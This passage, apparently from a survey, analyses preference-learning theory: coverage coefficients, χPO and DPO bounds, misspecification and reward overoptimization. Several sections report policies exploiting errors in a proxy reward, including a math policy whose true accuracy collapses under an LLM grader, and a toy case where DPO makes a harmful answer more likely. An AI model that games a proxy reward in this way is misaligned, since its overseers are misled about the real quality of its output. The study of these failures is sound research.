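A class complexity of 100 is far too small for a real model. A model with one billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. With perfect coverage (C = 1), the leading term is about 2,550 times the reward range. Reducing it to the size of the reward range would take about 600 billion comparisons.

With 92,900 comparisons and C = 1, the leading term is below 1 only if about 2,450 bits are enough to specify any policy in the class, or 153 parameters at 16 bits each. With C = 4, the limit is 38 parameters.

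This problem also arises outside preference learning. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says that classical bounds are vacuous for neural networks largely because the networks have so many parameters. Many parameter settings produce nearly the same policy, so counting those settings as one would give a smaller number, but nobody has computed that count for χPO's policy class.

### Coverage relative to the reward class

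Density ratios ignore the possibility that a reward model generalizes from one response to another, as in Song and colleagues' linear example. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that takes this into account. Let e(a, b) be the error of a candidate reward on the difference between responses a and b. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates in the reward class, of

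(average of e(a, b) with a from the comparator and b from a fixed baseline policy) / √(average of e(a, b)² over the recorded pairs),

or zero if that is negative. It is large only if some candidate fits the recorded pairs well and still misjudges the comparator. When the baseline is the policy that produced one response in each pair, the coefficient is at most the square root of the comparator's largest density ratio to the policy that produced the other. It reaches that value if the class contains every possible function.

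The coefficient can be far smaller for a restricted class of reward functions. Suppose the reward is a linear function of known features, and the comparator always gives the same response, which is three standard deviations better than average along one direction in feature space. If π_ref produces that response with probability e^(−100), then C^π is e^100, or about 10⁴³, while the class-relative coefficient is 3/√2, or about 2.1.

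Zhan and colleagues prove that their method, FREEHAND, has a shortfall of at most a constant times

coefficient × κ × √( log(complexity of the reward class / δ) / n ).

For the Bradley-Terry model with R = 1, κ is 5.1. A linear reward on 16 features has a log complexity of about 16 × log n, so with 92,900 comparisons and a hidden constant of 1, the bound for the comparator above is 0.48. This is not vacuous, even though the density ratio is extremely large. With 4,096 features, which is closer to the width of a language model's internal representation, the bound rises to 7.7.

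The theorem also guarantees that FREEHAND does at least as well as the baseline policy, whatever the size of the class, because the coefficient is zero when the comparator is the baseline itself. But at a billion parameters this guarantee has little content. FREEHAND maximizes the worst-case advantage over the baseline among all rewards whose log-likelihood is within some tolerance of the best. The theorem sets that tolerance in proportion to the log complexity, which here is about 11 billion. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst possible log-likelihoods on 92,900 pairs differ by at most 92,900, so no reward is excluded. If the class is rich enough, returning the baseline unchanged maximizes the worst-case advantage.

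The new coefficient also does not remove the worst case. Zhan and colleagues prove that for some problems the error must grow with the density ratio of whole responses, and that good coverage of each step is not enough. Whole-response ratios can be exponentially larger than per-step ratios. For example, a ratio of 2 at each of 30 tokens multiplies to about a billion. The result also does not carry over to χPO, since Huang and colleagues say that tighter coefficients of this kind appear to be out of reach for their proof technique.

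### Language models with non-vacuous bounds

Large models can nevertheless have informative bounds. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first ones by compressing models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. A compression bound depends on the length of the model's own description rather than on all the settings its parameters could have taken. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) argues that those bounds were non-vacuous only for compressed GPT-2 variants that produced ungrammatical text. It obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters by treating tokens rather than documents as the data points.

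These results concern the prediction of text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer. Their theorem states that, with high probability, average reward on new prompts is at least the average on the m training prompts minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √( [b log 2 + 2 log b + log(2/δ)] / 2m ),

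where b is the length in bits of the compressed change to the model and k is the number of responses sampled per prompt. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A model's random choice of tokens would normally complicate such a proof. The team handled it by treating the randomness as a separate input, drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the model, so that each response becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model.

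To make b small, they first trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B with no unusual restrictions. They then trained a student on the teacher's token-by-token feedback on the student's own responses. For the student they used TinyLoRA, which expresses the weight changes with very few trainable numbers, and they finally rounded those numbers to five levels. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. Standard LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, gave vacuous bounds on the same model even at its smallest size.

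In three of the four areas, generalizing to new prompts weakened the bound by 7 to 8 points. Solving the formula for b gives roughly 6,000 to 8,000 bits, or up to a kilobyte.

A class of one-kilobyte updates would shrink the leading term of Theorem 3.1 from 2,550 to about 1.8 at C = 1. About 300,000 comparisons would then bring the term below 1, so compression removes most of the gap. However, the square root of the comparator's coverage still multiplies the result, and the class would still have to contain the ideal policy, which is less plausible for one-kilobyte updates than for a billion parameters.

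The two kinds of bound also guarantee different things. Zhu, Alur and Kang's verifier can score any response correctly, so their theorem needs no coverage coefficient. Applied to a learned reward, the same theorem would guarantee that a high proxy score on training prompts carries over to new prompts, which can hold even when the policy is badly overoptimized.

If a trusted reward is available, a simpler guarantee is also possible. Zhu, Alur and Kang show that the compression term disappears from the bound if the evaluation prompts were not used in training. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 responses to each, their formula gives a margin of 2.4 points at 95 percent confidence, regardless of model size. Evaluating a policy with a gold reward on held-out prompts therefore gives a non-vacuous guarantee about that policy, but only for that reward and prompt distribution.

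### Keeping coverage small with best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling avoids both of the large numbers in Theorem 3.1 because its coverage coefficient is about N/2 and its error bound contains the reward model's measured error ε instead of a parameter count. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 under π_ref and a correlation of 0.9 with a suitably scaled proxy, ε is 0.087. On average, the proxy then overrates the chosen response by at most 0.25 at N = 16 and 0.62 at N = 100. Both bounds are informative on a scale from 0 to 1.

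Best-of-n sampling can move only a limited distance from the reference policy. With n = 100, the KL divergence is only 3.6 nats. Matching the 30 nats of the gold-reward run would take more than 10¹³ samples per prompt, and the best-of-n bound would then be vacuous too.

### Attempts to measure coverage

Huang and colleagues' coefficient is an average, so a few extreme ratios can dominate it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use a coverage profile, the share of a target policy's responses whose density ratio to the model is at least N. They prove that when answers are either right or wrong, this share determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N falls short of the target with about N samples.

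The profile can be much less alarming than C. Suppose a comparator follows π_ref 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives a response that π_ref produces once in 10¹² draws. Its C is about 10⁸, but only 1 percent of its responses have a ratio above 100. Theorem 3.1 holds for all comparators at once, so it also applies to the same policy without the rare response. That policy has a C of 1, and its expected reward is lower by at most 1 percent of the reward range.

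Removing responses with large ratios only works if most of the comparator's responses have modest ones. At a KL of 30 nats, with log z normally distributed as before, only about 1 response in 5,000 has a ratio below 17, so almost nothing would remain after removing the others.

Chen and colleagues measured the coverage profile in transformers trained to find paths through graphs. The target was the known distribution that generated the data, and the model was the transformer being trained. KL divergence improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts better than KL did. When they made the sequences longer, the final KL grew in proportion to the length, while coverage stayed about the same.

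They warn that neither quantity can be estimated in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. One exception is learning from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. To choose among saved versions of a model, they propose a workaround called a tournament. For each candidate, one counts how often each rival gives a recorded response at least N times the candidate's probability, then selects the candidate whose highest count is lowest. On the graph task, the tournament chose better versions than KL did.

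In preference learning, the probabilities under both π_ref and a trained policy are usually available, so a few hundred samples from that policy would be enough to estimate the share whose probability ratio is above a threshold. C itself would be much harder to estimate because it depends on rare, extreme ratios. None of the preference-learning experiments in the preceding sections reports either quantity, although several report KL.

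Nguyen and colleagues come closest to measuring a coverage coefficient. They report falling density ratios, which they credit for their method's early stopping. If π_ref had generated the recorded responses, the true average ratio would always be 1, so a falling sample average would mean that probability was moving to responses missing from the sample. But the recorded responses were summaries that probably came from elsewhere, so the falling ratios only suggest poor coverage and do not give a coefficient.

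### The right shape with the wrong constant

A bound can be useless as a number and still describe how performance changes with the amount of data. Suppose that true rewards are roughly normal under π_ref with standard deviation σ. For large C, the best policy with coverage C then earns about σ√(2 log C) more than π_ref. If a method's shortfall against that policy is at most A√C, where A shrinks like 1/√n, its gain over π_ref is at least

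σ√(2 log C) − A√C

for every C. The best choice of C grows almost in proportion to n, so the guaranteed gain grows like the square root of log n.

That is the growth Aouad and colleagues measured in peak gold score between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They did not use χPO, but taking the peak of each run has much the same effect as tuning the penalty. The match is weaker than it looks, because their data did not determine the exact formula and normally distributed rewards are unbounded, while the theorem assumes a bounded range.

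The constant is off by many orders of magnitude. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula guarantees no gain until n reaches hundreds of billions, but Aouad and colleagues saw gains from hundreds of comparisons. The part of the model class that matters in practice must therefore be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

The theorem's best β also grows with the complexity of the class. For a comparator with C = 4, it is 0.12 if the complexity is 100, which is near the values that developers use, but about 1,300 with a billion parameters. Nobody could use the theorem to set β, but it predicts that performance suffers when β is either too low or too high. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, gold reward under the chi-squared penalty fell by 7.7 at a tenth of the best β and by only 0.8 at a thousand times the best β. The bound does not reflect this asymmetry,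 because it gets worse at the same rate in both directions. A very strong penalty just leaves the policy near π_ref, so the loss it causes is limited, while the term βC keeps growing with β.

### Do vacuous bounds rank methods correctly?

Vacuous bounds would still rank methods correctly if they were all too large by the same factor. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have tested whether bounds rank methods correctly in practice.

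In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and calculated over 40 measures for each, many of them taken from theoretical bounds. They compared each measure with the actual gap between training and test performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the two put a pair of networks in the same order. A score of 1 means they agree on every pair, and −1 means they disagree on every pair. Some measures based on the size of the weights had negative correlations, so they tended to predict a smaller gap for the network that had the larger one. Measures of how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights did much better.

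Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several published bounds moved in the wrong direction, growing with the number of training examples while the actual test error fell. They also constructed problems in which training finds an accurate classifier, but any bound of the standard kind, which must hold for all classifiers under consideration, is nearly vacuous, even if those are only the classifiers that training produces. Their proof concerns two-sided bounds, and the maximum likelihood results behind χPO's guarantee use a one-sided argument, so the proof does not show that preference-learning bounds must fail in the same way.

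The closest precedent in reinforcement learning is *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023). They took 155 environments from common benchmarks, simplified them so that the theoretical quantities could be calculated exactly, and compared bounds on the data needed with the performance of standard algorithms. Earlier bounds did not correlate well with success. A new bound, based on how many steps an agent must look ahead if it judges later steps by acting randomly, correlated better. It came from the observation that the algorithms tended to succeed where the actions that looked best under random play were also best under optimal play.

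The number of comparisons, the class complexity and the exponential in R appear in much the same form in the bounds for DPO and χPO, so they cannot affect how the two methods rank. The ranking depends on coverage. The density ratios that DPO's policy class must allow grow exponentially with 1/β, while χPO's bound contains only the comparator's coverage coefficient. For any well-covered comparator, χPO therefore has a far better guarantee than DPO on every dataset.

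The theorem always ranks χPO above DPO, so it cannot explain why the measured ranking changes. χPO had a large lead over DPO at a low β, but it had no lead at the standard setting and did worse than DPO in some of Rashidinejad and Tian's tuned tests. Some of those tests fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but even where the theorem applies, it doesn't predict when χPO's advantage will be large or small.

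### A ranking test for preference methods

An equivalent test would need a comparator with known coverage, such as best-of-N sampling with the gold reward. Its coverage coefficient can be calculated from N alone, and its average gold reward is easy to measure, so each trained policy's shortfall against it can be measured too. Repeating the test with several values of N would show whether the shortfall grows with coverage as a theorem predicts.

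The data should also meet as many of the theorems' assumptions as possible. π_ref should generate both responses in each pair, and the labels should be sampled using the Bradley-Terry formula with the gold reward. Multiplying the gold reward by a constant before labeling would change R without changing which responses are good. Under Theorem 3.1, tripling R from 1 to 3 makes the leading term 55 times larger relative to the reward range. That predicted increase is large enough to test with a few runs.

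The test should vary one factor at a time, as Jiang and colleagues' study did: the method, β, the number of comparisons, R and the size of the model. Otherwise a bound could score well overall just because it improves with more data, even if it ranks the methods in the wrong order. Each method would need its own range of β, and the test would have to score the final gold reward and the drop from its peak separately.

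One task would not be enough to test whether the bounds rank methods correctly. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so a meaningless bound would rank them all correctly by chance about 4 percent of the time, and noise between random seeds could easily swap two methods with similar results. Testing with several gold models, reference policies and prompt sets would show whether a correlation holds beyond one problem.

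Finally, the bounds would need to predict overoptimization better than simpler measures do. KL divergence from π_ref is easy to measure and already tracks much of the decline in gold reward within a run. If the coverage profile or a theorem's bound ranked runs no better than KL does, the theory would do little to help a developer choose a method. The most informative comparisons would be between policies with the same KL but different coverage, because the chi-squared and KL accounts of overoptimization predict different results only in those cases.

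## What realizability and exact optimization leave out

The theorems also make assumptions about the learner, so smaller constants alone would not make a bound apply to a real training run. Theorem 3.1 for χPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and data from π_ref, but it also requires that the policy class contain the ideal policy and that training find the policy with the lowest χPO loss in that class.

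Realizability is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the ideal policy changes with β. A language model exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so if the scores can shift by any multiple of the true reward, the model's class contains DPO's ideal policy at every β. For χPO, the scores must instead shift by log z, where z + log z is a linear function of the reward. This shift is not a multiple of the reward, and its shape changes with β.

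### Where the assumptions enter the proof

Most of χPO's proof works for any policy. Every policy with positive probabilities is ideal under its own implicit reward, and the Cauchy-Schwarz step needs only an average under π_ref. So even if π̂ does not minimize the loss,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ √C · ε + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and ε² is the average squared error in π̂'s implicit reward differences over pairs from π_ref. Realizability and exact optimization have a single job, which is to make ε² shrink in proportion to log(|Π|/δ)/n. Huang and colleagues use them in the maximum likelihood step and nowhere else.

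If the class does not contain the ideal policy, more data reduces ε only to roughly the error of the best fit in the class, and coverage multiplies that remaining error. If ε is still 0.1 with unlimited data, C = 4, β = 0.05 and the hidden constants are 1, each of the three terms in the bound is 0.2. Lowering β to 0.005 raises the ε²/β term to 2. With a misspecified class, setting β in proportion to 1/√n therefore eventually weakens the guarantee, because ε stops shrinking while ε²/β keeps growing.

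### A fit that reverses two rare responses

Suppose a reward model is linear in two features, length and correctness. The true reward rises with length up to a point and then falls, which no linear function can represent. The table shows the weights that best fit an unlimited number of Bradley-Terry comparisons between responses from π_ref. The last two columns show the policy that results from the fitted reward at β = 0.1.

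| Response | Length | Correctness | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | KL penalty (as in DPO) | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.332 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The fit is nearly perfect on the three common responses, but it ranks D well above E when the true order is reversed. Collecting more pairs would not help, since these weights already minimize the loss on infinite data. The root-mean-square error ε is about 0.04, but for a policy that always gives D, with a coverage coefficient of 1,000, the actual error is 0.96.

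The KL-penalized policy gets a true reward of 0.26, slightly less than the reference policy's 0.27, while the χPO policy gets 0.39. The chi-squared penalty therefore protects against this kind of error as well as against sampling error in a small dataset. However, much of the gap comes from using the same β for both policies, since the KL-penalized policy gets 0.37 at β = 0.2.

Neither policy finds E, which is the best response. Pessimism limits the harm from a misspecified reward but does not correct the reward.

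### DPO as a projection

In DPO, the policy's parameters limit which implicit rewards it can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data picks the implicit reward that minimizes the KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. How often each pair appears doesn't matter if the policy can represent the true reward, but otherwise it determines which errors DPO makes.

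Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO learns that the first is better by 1 and sets θ to 1/β.

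At β = 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33 to 9 percent, and the probability of the second best rises to 67 percent. Average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even though data is unlimited, optimization is exact and no density ratio can exceed 3, so good coverage alone does not protect DPO.

The example also breaks the theorems' assumption that the reference policy generated the pairs. The uniform reference policy would have made all three comparisons equally common, and DPO would then move θ in the right direction. When the other two comparisons are equally common, the order reverses only if the first-against-third comparison makes up more than about 65 percent of the data. The example is therefore most relevant to the public datasets whose responses came from other models.

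A separate reward model avoids the problem here because it can learn all three rewards exactly, and reinforcement learning then finds the best θ for them. This fits Song and colleagues' argument for using one.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. AuxDPO restricts these offsets to directions that, to a first approximation, leave the ideal policy unchanged. They let the model match any true reward without distorting the policy.

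They tested three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by checking whether each scored a chosen response above a rejected one. In all 12 comparisons, AuxDPO improved on the starting model more than DPO did. Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4 percent to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO.

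These results are weaker evidence for the theory than for the method. The analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, whereas overoptimization is worst at a small β. It also assumes far more possible responses than parameters, but the training set contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. In that case, the only offsets that satisfy the restriction exactly on the training data are generally all zero, which would leave plain DPO. The implementation only penalizes violations, so the gain may come from the looser fit this allows. Neither test measures gold reward against drift.

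### How far trained models are from the ideal policy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared trained models with the policy that perfect training would produce. (They are not the team behind *The Coverage Principle*.) They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60 percent on common datasets.

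Even the ideal policy may not rank every pair correctly. If a share p of raters prefer one response to another, perfect training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer a response that π_ref makes e^20 times less likely than the alternative. At β = 0.1 the factor is 3^10, or about e^11, so the ideal policy still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.05 the factor is about e^22, so the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly.

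On AlpacaFarm's validation data, four well-known models had ranking accuracies of 53 or 54 percent after adjusting for length. Their median ideal accuracies over a range of β were between 73 and 98 percent. These ideal figures may be too high, because the calculation uses the observed share of raters as the true preference probability. When a few raters happen to agree on a pair, the preference therefore looks much stronger than it is.

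Chen and colleagues also trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. In their main example, with Pythia-2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. They prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of how much more likely π_ref makes the rejected response. At β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking becomes correct.

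The gap shows that these models are far from the ideal policy, but not whether their model classes lack that policy or training stopped before reaching it. A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good responses, and the researchers do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During one epoch of DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. The policy was still improving by the theory's own measure of fit, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain the decline.

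### Preferences that no reward can represent

Huang and colleagues prove that general preferences allow no single-policy guarantee (Theorem 7.1). The learner's goal in this setting is to find a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The result holds even if the learner knows the correct preference model is one of two.

For example, say responses a and b tie, and π_ref produces each half the time but never produces c. In one world, a beats c 75 percent of the time and c always beats b. In the other, a and b swap roles. The minimax winner is a in the first world and b in the second, and its largest density ratio to π_ref is 2 in both. The data compares only a and b, which tie in both worlds, so it looks the same in both.

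Whatever policy the learner chooses, some rival beats it at least 58 percent of the time in at least one of the two worlds. This could not happen under Bradley-Terry, because two responses that tie have the same reward, so c would do equally well against both.

The learner needs information about possible challengers as well as about the winner. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that works under a stronger condition. For any policy, the data must cover some challenger that does almost as well against it as the strongest challenger does. The error bound grows in proportion to the coverage limit instead of its square root.

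### When a better loss gives a worse policy

Theorem 3.1 has no term for the learning rate or training time. For an unfinished run, only the policy's current error ε enters the bound. Two policies with similar losses can still have errors in different places.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, construct a case with three responses and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry. The first response beats the second 90 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 60 percent of the time. They calculate the DPO loss at β = 1 by comparing each policy's own responses with the initial policy's, using exact preference probabilities.

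| Policy | First | Second | Third | DPO loss | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50 | 0 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69 | 0.87 |
| Q | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70 | 0.86 |

P has a lower DPO loss than Q, but it wins slightly less often against the initial policy and has drifted slightly further from it. These small differences show that a lower DPO loss need not improve either part of the objective that DPO is meant to optimize. Nothing is misspecified here, since the ideal policy, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, is available, and a learner that reached it would have no problem. If both responses in each pair come from the initial policy, as in the offline theorems, P still has a lower loss than Q (0.84 against 0.93). But both losses are then higher than the initial policy's, so this version is less likely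 to arise during successful training.

Likelihood displacement, the drop in the probability of preferred responses that several teams have seen in DPO runs, can do more damage. For example, a model might have only one trainable parameter, which controls how firmly it refuses a dangerous request. A polite refusal has a firmness of 1, a blunt refusal 2, and a harmful answer −1. If annotators prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one, DPO lowers the parameter, which makes the harmful answer more likely.

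Starting from equal probabilities, lowering the weight on firmness by 0.5 improves the loss on the recorded pair, but it also raises the probability of the harmful answer from 33 to 63 percent and cuts that of the polite refusal from 33 to 23 percent.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found a similar failure in language models. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less safe by shifting probability to responses with the opposite meaning. This happens when the preferred and rejected responses are too similar. The paper scores each pair based on the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two responses, and removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the failure. A coverage coefficient would not identify those pairs, because it depends on how often responses appear and not on how the model represents them.

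Optimization also causes problems when the policy trains directly on a preference model. Zhang and Ranganath, who were also on Chen and colleagues' team, trained Pythia-2.8B with 72 combinations of dataset, objective, β and source of preferences. One source was the oracle, a judge model that both labeled the data and scored the results.

Training on the oracle's own preferences did not reliably beat training on a learned approximation. With the standard reinforcement learning objective on Anthropic's dialogue data at β = 0.1, the policy trained on a learned reward won 69 percent of comparisons, and the version that used the oracle won 50 percent. Across all runs, training loss predicted win rate better than β or the source of preferences did. This correlation is only a rough guide, because the losses are not strictly comparable between objectives. Still, low gold reward at the end of training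 does not by itself show that errors in the proxy caused it.

### Two procedures with the same ideal policy

Resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy after each round, as OCRM does, tests more directly whether theorems about the optimum can predict measured quality. If each round reaches its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), and the second multiplies this by exp(r̂/β) again, giving π_ref · exp(2r̂/β). After i rounds, the policy is exactly the optimum of a single run at β/i. Any bound that depends only on that optimum is therefore the same for both procedures.

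The measured results differ. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data and evaluate the results. The table gives win rates in percent against reference summaries.

| Policy | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
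|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. For the smallest Pythia model, neither any fixed β nor lowering β during training matched the gold score achieved with resets. Judging only by the weaker effective penalty, one would have expected more overoptimization.

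Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of solution that training finds. If small changes to a response barely affect its true quality, a proxy reward that jumps sharply between two similar responses must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error. Long training within each round appears to move the policy toward flatter regions. In one run, the gradient norm rose after each reset and then fell, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses as the norm fell.

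They also penalize the size of the gradient directly. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preferences and judging the results, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with this penalty won 59.2 percent of comparisons, against 52.8 percent with a KL penalty. The gains were below 2 points for the two smaller policies. When a language model graded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to grade-school math problems, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without regularization. It reached 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty.

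The explanation is less certain than the results. The supporting theorem assumes a continuous action with Gaussian noise rather than a string of tokens, and it does not rule out a flat region where the proxy is wrong. Resets also require many more gradient steps. Resets did not help DPO, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to its lack of a separate reward model with peaks to exploit. Whatever the cause, the training path changed the gold win rate by more than most of the differences between penalties in earlier experiments.

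### Guarantees for misspecified models

Huang and colleagues describe realizability as a standard assumption for sample-efficient reinforcement learning, though theorists do not usually claim that it is literally true. The assumption is useful because if a method fails even when its class contains the right answer, as DPO does in their four-action example, a richer model will not fix the failure.

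Other theorems drop the realizability assumption. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a learner that fits a function from a given class on one distribution and uses it on another. The paper assumes that some function in the class is within a fixed error of the truth everywhere. Ordinary least squares can multiply this error by an amount that depends on the density ratio between the two distributions. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this multiplication, still learns at the best possible statistical rate, and yields guarantees for offline reinforcement learning.

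The two-feature example shows how much such a guarantee could help. Some linear function, with a suitable constant, is within 0.17 of the true reward on all five responses. It gives D a reward of 0.37 and E 0.63, which ranks them correctly. The standard fit was off by 0.96 on D, nearly six times 0.17.

This function does worse on the common responses. It scores B and C 0.23 and 0.57, although they are equally good. The fixed error also has to hold on responses that rarely or never appear in the data, and nobody can check that for a language model. If the best function in the class is badly wrong about a single strange response, the guarantee is weak for every policy. The regression result also assumes a numerical target for each response, so applying it to preference pairs would take further work.

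A developer can measure the error instead of making assumptions about the class and the optimizer. The best-of-N theorem and the correlated-proxy theorem already allow this, and the inequality at the start of this section allows it for χPO. At any checkpoint, the developer could sample pairs from π_ref, score them with a gold reward, and compare the score differences with the policy's implicit reward differences. The resulting estimate of ε includes error from misspecification and unfinished training. However, it requires a gold reward, and the bound still grows with the comparator's coverage.

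## Why different theorems favour different penalties

The guarantees for χPO and best-of-N weaken as the comparator's coverage coefficient grows. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove a bound for the chi-squared penalty that contains no coverage coefficient at all, and it holds for a learner that uses no pessimism. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two results score the learned policy differently. χPO's theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward alone. Zhao and colleagues bound the shortfall in

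J(π) − β · D(π),

where J(π) is the average true reward and D(π) is the divergence from π_ref that training penalizes. The best policy under this score depends on β and on the choice of divergence.

### One learned policy, four scores

Suppose a prompt has two responses. π_ref gives the common one 99 percent of the time, with a true reward of 0.5, and the rare one 1 percent of the time, with a true reward of 1. A dataset of 100 responses drawn from π_ref has a 37 percent chance of missing the rare one. If it does, and the learner assumes that the rare response is also worth 0.5, the two estimated rewards are equal, so the learned policy is π_ref under any of the penalties.

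The table scores this policy with β = 0.1. For comparison, the last column scores a policy that always gives the rare response.

| Score | Ideal policy's probability of the rare response | Shortfall of the learned policy | Shortfall of always giving the rare response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 100% | 0.495 | 0 |
| True reward minus forward KL | 80% | 0.241 | infinite |
| True reward minus reverse KL | 60% | 0.086 | 0.051 |
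| True reward minus chi-squared | 6% | 0.012 | 4.467 |

The learned policy's true reward falls short of the maximum by almost half of the reward range, but its chi-squared score is nearly perfect, because even the ideal policy under that score gives the rare response only 6 percent of the time. The policy that always gives the best response has the highest possible true reward and the worst possible chi-squared score.

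### Why a penalty speeds up learning

Without a penalty, a learner that confuses two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 can lose 0.1. The loss is proportional to the error. A penalty turns the score into a smooth curve with a peak. A small error in the reward then moves the policy a short way from the peak, and the cost is proportional to the square of that distance. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so the penalized shortfall can shrink like 1/n. Reaching a target shortfall of ε then takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². (In this section ε is the target, not the error of the reward model.)

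The calculation is short for chi-squared. Let e be the true reward of a response minus its estimated reward, z the ideal policy's density ratio and ẑ the learned policy's. The learned policy maximizes the estimated reward minus a quadratic penalty. On that estimate, the ideal policy therefore scores lower by at least β/2 times the average of (z − ẑ)² under π_ref. Replacing the estimated reward with the true one changes the comparison by the average of (z − ẑ)e. So

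shortfall ≤ average under π_ref of [ (z − ẑ)e − β(z − ẑ)²/2 ] ≤ (average under π_ref of e²) / 2β.

The last step holds because a quadratic of this form never exceeds e²/2β, whatever z and ẑ are. The only error left in the bound is on responses from π_ref, which generated the data, so no coverage coefficient appears. In the example, the bound is 0.0125 and the actual shortfall is 0.0124.

Zhao and colleagues prove this more generally, for every divergence whose function f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never drops below some positive constant. Chi-squared qualifies because its curvature is 1 everywhere. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on β, ε and the complexity of the reward class, so the result is close to optimal.

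### Reverse KL cannot avoid coverage

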